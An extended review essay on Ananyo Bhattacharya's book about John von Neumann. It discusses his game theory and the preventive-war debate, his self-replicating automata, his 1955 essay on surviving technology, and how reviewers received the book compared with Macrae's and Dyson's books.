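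Von Neumann influenced economics less directly than the book's thesis might suggest. Damiani, in *Theory of Games and Formal Political Theory*, notes that economists adopted game theory more slowly than von Neumann and especially Morgenstern had hoped. In 1950 John Nash extended the theory to games with any number of players, in which one side's gain need not be another's loss. Von Neumann reportedly told him the result was trivial, but much of what economists eventually adopted came from Nash.

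### Bombing at one o'clock

Bhattacharya's chapter on RAND covers Nash's work, the modelling of nuclear war and the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested it in January 1950 by having two colleagues play 100 rounds. Nash's theory implied that both should betray every time, but both cooperated in 60 rounds.

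That same year von Neumann is supposed to have said of the Soviet Union, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" *Prisoner's Dilemma*, American Heritage's notice of William Poundstone's book of the same name, reports that *Life* magazine quoted him in 1950. Historians usually trace the line to *Life*'s obituary, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), which appeared when he could no longer dispute the wording. The view itself is in little doubt, since Bhattacharya also reports that von Neumann supported attacking first.

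Alexander derives this view from the minimax theorem, which he restates as saying that you should assume your opponent will do whatever best serves their interests at your expense. He argues that in the late 1940s neither side could have retaliated after a nuclear attack, so whoever struck first would win. By this reasoning, America should have expected the Soviets to strike as soon as they had the bomb, so its best option was to strike before they got it.

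A small game shows the problem with this. The payoffs below are made up for illustration and come from neither Alexander nor Bhattacharya. Each pair lists the American payoff first and the Soviet payoff second.

| | Soviets wait | Soviets strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Americans wait** | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **Americans strike** | −10, −100 | −60, −60 |

An American planner who guards against the worst case will strike, since the worst result of striking is −60 and the worst result of waiting is −100. But if the Soviets wait, the Americans also do better by waiting, which gives them 0 rather than −10. The same holds for the Soviets, so peace is stable as long as each side expects it from the other. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because the game is not zero-sum. Both sides lose from war, so an opponent acting in their own interests won't always do you the most harm.

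With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if the chance that the Soviets will also wait is above 80%. The decision therefore depends on a forecast, and von Neumann was pessimistic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2022, Bhattacharya attributed von Neumann's support for a first strike to his expectation of a nuclear war within a decade, a belief that could lead someone to favor striking first without any game theory.

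Alexander could reply that he makes a stronger assumption, that striking first would have had "no downside". If so, the −10 becomes a gain, and striking is better whatever the other side does. The argument then works, but it no longer needs minimax and depends entirely on that assumption. Time's *Background For War* (1950) made the case for preventive war without any game theory, on the grounds that America's effective lead in atomic weapons would never be greater. Time nevertheless concluded that such a war would be a tragic blunder, because Soviet leaders could abandon their ruined cities and set themselves up in the capitals of Western Europe. The Americans would then have to bomb Europe, invade it or leave it to them. By 1950 it was also too late to strike before the Soviets had a bomb, since they had tested their first in August 1949.

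According to American Heritage, generals, members of Congress and Bertrand Russell were making the same case as von Neumann. It seems unlikely that they all based it on the minimax theorem. The best evidence for Alexander's reading comes from Ulam, who recalled that von Neumann's fears of an almost immediate calamity after the war had proved wrong. Ulam thought von Neumann perhaps took too rational a view of history, "possibly due to an over-formalized game theory approach". Ulam was a close friend, so his opinion deserves some weight, but it is a tentative guess about von Neumann's habits of mind.

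In the Literary Hub text, Bhattacharya calls von Neumann's enthusiasm for preventive war "transitory". Von Neumann's 1955 essay on technology is consistent with this change of mind. In it, he declined to predict whether war would come before 1980 and wrote that the world would do better to give up war as an instrument of policy.

### A machine that builds itself

In September 1948, at a symposium in Pasadena, California, von Neumann asked how a machine could make another as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than what it makes, whereas living things have offspring at least as complicated as they are. His design has three working parts and a description of them, which could be a long tape. The constructor builds whatever a description specifies from a supply of components. The copier duplicates any description. The controller runs the other two in order:

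1. The copier makes a second copy of the description.
2. The constructor follows the original description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller puts the copied description into the new machine and releases it.

The machine first copies the description as text, then carries it out as instructions. A description that had to include a full description of itself would need another inside that one, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoids this by having the description cover only the three working parts and having the copier duplicate it without interpreting it. The machine can also evolve. If the description includes plans for an extra device, the offspring will have that device too, and a copying error in those plans will pass to later generations without stopping reproduction.

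Von Neumann outlined all this in the 1948 lecture and worked out the detailed construction later, though Bhattacharya writes in the Literary Hub text that he "proved" it in the lecture. In one version, the machine floats among loose components of eight kinds, four for logic and four for structure, such as rigid girders and a device for joining them. It is hard to specify how a machine would find and grip real components, so von Neumann took up Ulam's suggestion to use a cellular automaton, an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. A pattern of roughly 200,000 squares could extend an arm into empty space and build a copy of itself there, one square at a time.

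Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, copying it and following it to make proteins. Von Neumann described this arrangement five years before James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA. The biologist Sydney Brenner later remarked that anyone who went only by the published record would conclude that Watson and Crick had relied on von Neumann's work, though they hadn't known of it.

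Bhattacharya discusses three later researchers whom von Neumann's automata influenced to different degrees. Nils Barricelli used the Princeton computer in 1953 to breed strings of numbers that reproduced, mutated and competed for space. He needed von Neumann's machine more than his theory, since he was mainly interested in how simple organisms might merge into complex ones. John Conway's Game of Life (1970) draws much more directly on von Neumann's work. Conway wanted a simpler grid than von Neumann's that could still do any computation, and found one with two states. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Stephen Wolfram studied even simpler automata, made of a single row of cells, and argued that rules of this sort might underlie physics. By his own account, he came up with such systems himself and only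 later learned their name and who had studied them before.

Engineers have also taken up the idea. The reading list for Gershenfeld in *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, an introduction to von Neumann's work on the subject, includes two 2005 papers in *Nature* on machines that replicate and a 2022 paper on self-replicating swarms of modular robots.

Ulam's memoir complicates Freeman Dyson's view that von Neumann's work became less deep over time. Ulam thought that von Neumann played safe early in his career by solving problems others already considered important. In Ulam's view, he became confident enough to try to create a new mathematical discipline, the theory of automata, only towards the end of his life, and had time only to begin it. If Ulam is right, the book's longest chapter, on automata, covers some of von Neumann's most original work.

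At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any aliens. Thirty years later, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that we must be alone. He reasoned that at least some intelligent species would build self-replicating probes, which would have had billions of years to spread across the galaxy, yet we have found none in the solar system. But aliens might be unable to build such probes, or might not want to. Von Neumann also thought we were alone. Soon after Hiroshima, he joked that exploding stars were civilisations that had failed to live together but had at least achieved "togetherness by cosmic suicide".

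### The singularity

Near the end of the book, Bhattacharya credits von Neumann with coining the term "singularity" in conversation with Ulam. The source is Ulam, who wrote after von Neumann's death that they had discussed how technology was advancing ever faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity. Ulam doesn't say which of them chose the word, and his account isn't specifically about intelligent machines.

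In the Literary Hub text, Bhattacharya writes that people still debate whether the arrival of an artificial superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than any human) would be good or bad. It might fulfil all our desires, pamper us like pets or wipe us out. He attributes these possibilities to unnamed "thinkers" and does not say which he expects.

Von Neumann worried about computers. Spinney (2021), in *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors*, writes that in 1945, exhausted by his work on the bomb, von Neumann told his wife Klára that the computer would one day be more important and perhaps more dangerous. According to The Nation, he also foresaw disaster if people couldn't "keep pace with what they create", and Klára gave him sleeping pills and a strong drink. His fear was probably about the pace of invention in general, as it was in the essay he published ten years later.

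### "Can We Survive Technology?"

In 1955 *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to imagine the country's next 25 years. *Americans to Celebrate* (Ellenberg, 2025) lists the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren among the contributors. Von Neumann's essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, appeared in June. He argued that faster transport, communication and weapons had mainly enlarged the area that any action affected, rather than saved time. Countries had coped for two centuries by spreading out, he wrote, but they had no room left now that the area was the whole earth.

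Von Neumann then rejected banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long, and that even military secrecy lasts only about five years. A ban would have to cover the whole world, because any country that broke it would gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. He also thought people would give up technology only after a disaster.

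Bans have worked better than von Neumann expected. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and almost all of them kept to the agreement without anything like a world government. That case was easier than the ones he had in mind, because industry could find substitutes and the chemicals had little military value. His argument is still strong for technologies that armies want.

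Von Neumann ends the essay by naming the only qualities he thought anyone could specify in advance: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Alexander reads this as the smartest man in the world admitting that he isn't sure what to do. That's fair, but von Neumann did offer a little more. He would have preferred an end to war, though he doubted that fear of it would last. He also called for new political institutions and a long series of small, correct decisions. Bhattacharya suggests the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, as an attempt at such an institution. It is a modest example, since the panel assesses research and has no power over what governments do.

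Some of the essay's predictions were better than others. Von Neumann thought that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he was right to take the effect seriously. He also expected that within a few decades energy might be as free as air, and that countries would be deliberately changing the climate, perhaps by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice to melt it. He discussed computers only as a form of automation, useful for calculation, factory control and planning.

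### Is the book about existential risk?

Alexander asks what connects atom bombs and computers to climate, game theory and self-replicators, and thinks Bhattacharya's "inspired answer" is existential risk, the danger that humanity destroys itself. This describes the end of the book well. Bhattacharya calls von Neumann's 1955 essay a meditation on "existential threats". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann* also treats it as an essay about global catastrophic risks.

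Alexander's question works less well for the book as a whole. It leaves out set theory and quantum mechanics, which have a chapter each, and it doesn't fit the auctions that came out of game theory, which pose no threat to survival. The Nation quotes a remark by Dyson that fits more of the book. He said von Neumann's gift was to turn problems in every area of mathematics into problems of logic. That applies to sets, games and replicators, though less obviously to the bomb. Existential risk is a good reason to care about von Neumann now, but it explains little about how he came to work on so many subjects.

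Bhattacharya has since written about a different worry, the effect of artificial intelligence on mathematics. His article *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, published in *The Spectator* in May 2026, describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also reports that a start-up's AI had translated Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into a form that a computer could check. Bhattacharya welcomes tools that suggest ideas, check proofs and take over drudgery, but he fears that mathematicians will accumulate correct proofs that nobody understands, and that few people will bother to look for a more illuminating proof once a machine has found one. He sees the same danger in art and literature. The article does not discuss catastrophic risk or regulation.

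## What reviewers said, and how the book differs from Macrae's and Dyson's

Most reviewers admired Bhattacharya's explanations of the science but wanted more about von Neumann himself. Michael Orthofer, who listed nine newspaper and magazine reviews for the Complete Review, described their consensus in roughly the same way and largely agreed with it.

### Praise for the science

David Bodanis wrote in the *Financial Times* that Bhattacharya sets von Neumann's work in context "as comfortably as I've ever seen it done". John Gribbin said in *Literary Review* (*1921*) that nobody he had read explained the significance of the work better, though he thought the book just missed its target "on another" level. *The Economist*, as quoted on Penguin's page, called Bhattacharya "a clear and authoritative guide". Stephen Budiansky, who had written a life of Gödel, said in the *Wall Street Journal* (*'The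 Man From the Future' Review*) that the account of Gödel's incompleteness theorem was the best he had ever seen, but he doubted that anyone can explain quantum mechanics to a general audience.

Publishers Weekly thought the book would enthral readers who already knew the material and probably daunt the rest. The Berlin reviewer found the details of bomb construction a little tiring, and Samanth Subramanian, in The New Republic, would have cut a few pages on RAND's planning for nuclear war. Both objected to material about weapons, which suggests that the mathematics wasn't what bothered them.

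The publisher's quotations make the reception look warmer than it was. Penguin quotes Jennifer Szalai of the *New York Times* as calling the book "Vivid", but her review, which an Indian newspaper titled *The genius who saw tomorrow*, uses that word for the anecdotes. Penguin also leaves out her observation, later in the same sentence, that the book "bills itself as a biography" but is more devoted to ideas.

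Publisher's copy on the London Review Bookshop's site also calls it a *Financial Times* and *TLS* book of the year. Penguin's page quotes the *Financial Times* list, but no equivalent from the *TLS*. The *TLS* traditionally asks contributors for their personal choices, so its listing may mean only that one contributor liked the book. In his *TLS* review, Paul Duguid called the book important, but found von Neumann a figure "to be feared, and not simply applauded".

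### The missing man

Budiansky made the main complaint most bluntly when he wrote that the book is not a biography of John von Neumann, though he thought it a marvellous biography of von Neumann's ideas. Subramanian noticed that von Neumann "vanishes for pages at a time", and Publishers Weekly called him a bit player in his own story. Orthofer wanted considerably more about how von Neumann worked. He also noticed that Bhattacharya describes the custody agreement that sent von Neumann's daughter, Marina, to live with him once she turned twelve, but says almost nothing about what living with him was like.

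The glimpses of von Neumann made Szalai want more of him, but she could see the case for concentrating on the thoughts of a man whose daughter said that thinking was his first love. She also pointed out that Bhattacharya quotes von Neumann's bleak view that Hungarian Jews had to excel or face extinction, and a friend's memory of him as a cheerful optimist who loved money, but doesn't explore how both could be true of the same man.

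Some reviewers defended the balance. The reviewer at the Popular Science Books blog thought it "just right" and was glad to be spared the family history. Jon Turney, at The Arts Desk, argued that von Neumann's intellectual life was enough for one author to cover, and that an ordinary person might struggle to capture what it was like to be him.

The omission was clearly deliberate, since Bhattacharya told Frontline that he had never intended to write a biography, though readers who expected one can fairly point to the word "life" in the subtitle. Leaving out most of the two marriages does little harm to the book's argument, but how von Neumann dealt with colleagues matters more because it probably helps to explain his influence. People who get on with everyone hear about more problems, and more people listen to their solutions. Budiansky complains that Bhattacharya never explains how one person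 could affect so many fields, but Budiansky's own review offers part of an answer. Von Neumann defused arguments with a digression on Byzantine history or, more often, a dirty joke. He also understood how institutions worked, and used this to find jobs for scientists fleeing Nazi Germany.

Budiansky blames the sources, saying that Bhattacharya relied entirely on secondary ones and ignored the von Neumann papers at the Library of Congress, which include letters to both wives, financial records and daily calendars. Bhattacharya also quoted only published passages from Morgenstern's diaries. "Entirely" is too strong, since Marina von Neumann Whitman answered Bhattacharya's questions, but the criticism is serious because a calendar showing whom von Neumann met, and when, is evidence about how ideas spread as well as about his character.

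Budiansky thinks this also led to mistakes. A small one is the description of Morgenstern as an "oddball" for riding around Princeton in a suit and tie, which Budiansky says was not that unusual at the time. A much larger one is the common claim that von Neumann advocated a pre-emptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Budiansky says nothing von Neumann wrote, in public or in private, supports it. The line about bombing at one o'clock is only a reported remark, so the claim is less secure than Bhattacharya and most of his reviewers assume, though von Neumann could have advocated a strike in conversation without writing it down.

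### Individuals and institutions

David Nirenberg made a deeper criticism in The Nation in November 2022. He compared each of von Neumann's insights, as Bhattacharya presents it, to a cue ball that scatters a rack of other brilliant minds. Nirenberg thought this made the story clear but left out the institutions that made the discoveries possible. He said the book scarcely mentions the National Defense Research Committee or its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which between them coordinated nearly all American research for the war. Von Neumann's meeting with Goldstine on a railway platform also looks less like pure luck once the reader knows that both men worked for the army's proving ground at Aberdeen.

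Nirenberg also objected that the book portrays the Institute for Advanced Study mostly as a joke ("the Institute for Advanced Salaries") or as an obstacle to von Neumann's practical projects. He wrote that the institute funded the Princeton computer, insisted on sending out reports about it, and shared von Neumann's wish not to patent the results. He asked how different the history of computing would have been if a company, the military or a university keen on patents had been in charge.

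Nirenberg says in the review that he is the institute's director. That doesn't make him wrong, but his account flatters the institute. The army and navy also helped to pay for the computer. *Von Neumann's computer* (2012), Physics World's review of Dyson's book, describes the institute as "decidedly sniffy" about engineers, whom it at first put in a basement next to the men's toilets. Bhattacharya therefore had some reason to present the institute as an obstacle.

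Ourednik, in his preface to the French edition, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought the book avoided both the myth of the great man and the idea that technology advances regardless of who is involved. In his view, it does this by telling the history of a period alongside a life, and by introducing the people who inspired von Neumann and those who developed his ideas. Ourednik was writing for the publisher, so he had a reason to praise the book. But he and Nirenberg can both be right, because a book can describe many other people and still include little about the organisations that hired them.

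Ourednik also asked how many prodigies born to working-class families in Austria-Hungary never had von Neumann's teachers or access to science. He thought von Neumann had mostly accelerated the trends of his own social circle, including the growth of America's military-industrial complex.

Robinson regretted that Bhattacharya barely mentions Einstein once he and von Neumann are both in Princeton. Both men loathed Nazism. Einstein never went back to Europe after 1933, and when von Neumann did in 1949, he wrote to his wife that he felt "the opposite of nostalgia". They otherwise differed sharply. Von Neumann felt at home in America from the first day, gave parties at which liveried footmen served the guests, and backed the hydrogen bomb. Einstein avoided the parties and went on television in 1950 to attack the decision to develop the bomb, after which the FBI investigated him. Robinson was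 right to want this comparison. Reviewers and biographers often trace von Neumann's hawkishness to the loss of the Europe he had loved, but Einstein had suffered the same loss and opposed the bomb.

### The space given to women

Orthofer welcomed Bhattacharya's attention to women whose work historians had often overlooked, naming Grete Hermann, Adele Goldstine and Klára Dán. Charles Haywood, who reviewed the book on his site The Worthy House in July 2022, called this attention the book's worst fault. He thought these women had done nothing worth recording, and complained that Bhattacharya calls every woman scientist "brilliant". Much of this is explained by Haywood's view that women "should be discouraged from entering the sciences at all" and that men should have preference.

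Haywood is mostly wrong on the facts. He says that Bhattacharya never explains why Hermann's criticism matters, but her criticism exposed a real gap in von Neumann's proof about hidden variables. He reduces Dán's work on the ENIAC to some weather calculations, although she seems to have been mainly responsible for coding the neutron simulations. Even Haywood, the most hostile reviewer, agrees with the others that Bhattacharya explains the mathematics well.

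### Three books compared

Two earlier books cover much of the same material. Norman Macrae's *John von Neumann* (1992) is a full biography, and George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) is a history of the computer that von Neumann's team built in Princeton.

| | Macrae | Dyson | Bhattacharya |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The whole life, in order | One machine and the people around it | Mostly one field to a chapter, followed to the present |
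| **Sources** | Help from the family, and many interviews | The institute's archives, and interviews with survivors | Mainly published work, with help from his daughter |
| **The person** | At the centre throughout | The leading figure in a large cast | Mostly in the first chapter and the epilogue |
| **Politics** | On von Neumann's side | The bomb and the computer as one story | A hawk who later softened |
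| **Credit for the computer** | To von Neumann above anyone else | Heavy emphasis on the Princeton machine | The ENIAC to Eckert and Mauchly, the new design largely to von Neumann |

Macrae, like Bhattacharya, had worked at *The Economist*. The sociologist Robert Merton notes on the jacket, reprinted in Antikvarium.hu's bookseller listing *John von Neumann*, that Macrae finished a book Steve White had begun. According to Powell's, Macrae had the family's cooperation and drew on interviews across Europe and America. Publishers Weekly's *John Von Neumann* (1992) called the book affectionate and humanizing. The biography covers both marriages, the political differences with Einstein and the cancer that killed von Neumann.

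Other reviewers thought Macrae too fond of "Johnny". The Los Angeles Times' *The Nurturing of a Mathematics Genius* (1992) found the book absorbing but sometimes annoying, and partly obscured by hero worship. Kirkus Reviews (1992) was harsher. It said that Macrae's reverence damaged his credibility and that he ridiculed people with different politics, such as Bertrand Russell and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It also complained that von Neumann's private motives remained hidden, which is close to what reviewers later said about Bhattacharya. Macrae drew this complaint even though he had set out to tell the story of von Neumann's life and had the family's help, so Turney may be right that von Neumann is unusually hard to capture.

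Gaunerstorfer (1996), in *John von Neumann*, reviewed the German translation of Macrae's biography for an Austrian history journal. She admired the chapters on Budapest and the picture of von Neumann as a host who avoided quarrels. But she noted that the book has no footnotes, gives no precise sources for its quotations, and explains little of the mathematics. Instead of explaining it, Macrae relies on feats of memory and calculation, which she thought made von Neumann look more like a trained poodle than the father of the modern computer. The translation also dates the death of von Neumann's father to 1929 on one page and 1926 on another.

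She also found the treatment of nuclear weapons one-sided, with only a brief account of Einstein's opposing view. Gouvêa (1999), in *John von Neumann*, likewise thought that Macrae seemed to share many of von Neumann's political opinions. But Macrae offers a useful corrective. According to Publishers Weekly, he portrays von Neumann as an advocate of deterrence who foresaw that Stalin would soon have the bomb, which is closer to Budiansky's view than to Bhattacharya's.

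### Why so many from Budapest?

Von Neumann, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Leo Szilard were all Jews from Budapest who worked on the atomic bomb. Their colleagues called them the Martians. Bhattacharya quotes von Neumann's explanation of why one city produced them all, "a coincidence of some cultural factors". Austria-Hungary's mixture of liberalism and feudalism let Jews succeed in some careers but kept them from real power. This produced "a feeling of extreme insecurity" and a need to do something unusual or "face extinction". Bhattacharya takes this to mean that they knew Hungary's tolerance might end overnight.

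Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, was not persuaded that insecurity explains why Hungary stood out, because Jews all over Europe had reason to feel insecure. He preferred Macrae's explanation. Macrae argues that between 1870 and 1914 the brightest Jewish emigrants did best to choose New York or Budapest, because few other places let them rise nearly as far as their ability allowed. Budapest had excellent schools and affordable servants, and families from Russia could reach it without an ocean voyage. In the 1890s a price war cut the cheapest fare from Hamburg to New York from $20 to $10, while better cabins stayed expensive. So, Macrae says, poorer families tended to go to New York and ambitious, better-off ones to Budapest, where their children attended some of the best high schools in the world.

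Alexander supports this with memoirs and a 1905 study suggesting that many of the Jews who left for America were bankrupt or down on their luck. That is evidence for the New York half of the theory, but it doesn't show that the successful went to Budapest. He also assumes that talent runs in families for partly genetic reasons. Prosperous parents also provide tutors and libraries, and we can't separate the effects of genes and upbringing by looking at a handful of famous men. Von Neumann is an awkward example, because his father was born in the Hungarian town of Pécs in 1873, before the main wave of immigration that Macrae describes.

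Haywood rejects the insecurity theory for a different reason, that Bhattacharya offers no evidence from the time that anyone felt such fear. There is a little evidence, as Alexander reports that von Neumann's father had his sons learn several languages partly in case they had to flee. The family had better reason for fear in 1919, when there was violence first under a Communist government and then, after it fell, against Jews. But von Neumann was 15 by then and had long since shown his talent.

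The two explanations overlap more than Alexander acknowledges. According to the Los Angeles Times, Macrae also stresses that Hungarian aristocrats looked down on business and the professions, which left those careers open to educated newcomers. Von Neumann described the same opportunity. Macrae's theory better explains why so many able families were in Budapest, while von Neumann's better explains why their children worked so hard.

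### Dyson and the Princeton machine

George Dyson, who wrote *Turing's Cathedral*, is Freeman Dyson's son and grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study. *The Economist*'s review, *The history of computing* (2012), says that he spent ten years in its archives. He also interviewed surviving members of the Institute's computer project, most of them in their eighties. Gribbin pointed out in *OK Computer* that, despite its title, the book is more about von Neumann than Turing. Sullivan's *Physics Today* review, also titled *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), called it an engaging and authoritative account of how the hydrogen bomb and early computers developed together. Subramanian praised Bhattacharya for tracing the same connection, but Dyson had already devoted a whole book to it.

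Critics objected to the importance Dyson gave the Princeton machine. Physics World considered the book's most glaring flaw to be its presentation of this machine as the first practical computer. The EDSAC, at Cambridge in England, was working in May 1949, about 18 months before the Princeton machine, and several others started up in between. Jim Holt opened his review of Dyson in The New York Review of Books by calling the Princeton computer the first genuine one. Bill Mauchly, whose father had co-designed the ENIAC, wrote in to say that Holt had fallen into a trap Dyson had set. Mauchly granted that Dyson includes the facts about earlier machines, but said he brushes over them "in a mad love affair with all things von Neumann".

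Mauchly had a family interest in the matter, but his version of the charge is fairer than the one in *Physics World*. Holt replied that Dyson himself records the EDSAC's earlier start, so the fault is in emphasis. Holt also conceded that "von Neumann architecture" is something of a misnomer, because the ideas were not mainly von Neumann's.

The *Physics World* reviewer still thought the Princeton design was probably the most influential of its era. Laboratories at Los Alamos, RAND, Oak Ridge, Sydney and the Weizmann Institute in Israel, among others, copied it. But the reviewer added that so many people were inventing computers at once that "we would be in much the same place today" without it. This challenges the view that von Neumann was indispensable, though it concerns the Princeton machine and not the earlier EDVAC report.

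Bhattacharya wrote later than Macrae and Dyson and could draw on newer research. The Berlin reviewer credits him with material on Klára Dán that Macrae lacks. Dyson had already quoted her memoir, but Haigh and his colleagues didn't publish their studies of the ENIAC programs until 2014, after Dyson's book came out. Bhattacharya also covers set theory, quantum mechanics and game theory in more depth than either older book attempts. Morneau-Guerin calls his book "the ultimate reference" for the full range of von Neumann's work, and recommends Macrae, Whitman's memoir *The Martian's Daughter* and István Hargittai's *Martians of Science* for the man and the society he came from. Dyson remains the best of the three on how engineers got a computer built at an institute for theorists. When Budiansky reviewed Bhattacharya's book in 2022, no biographer had yet made full use of the letters and calendars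 at the Library of Congress.
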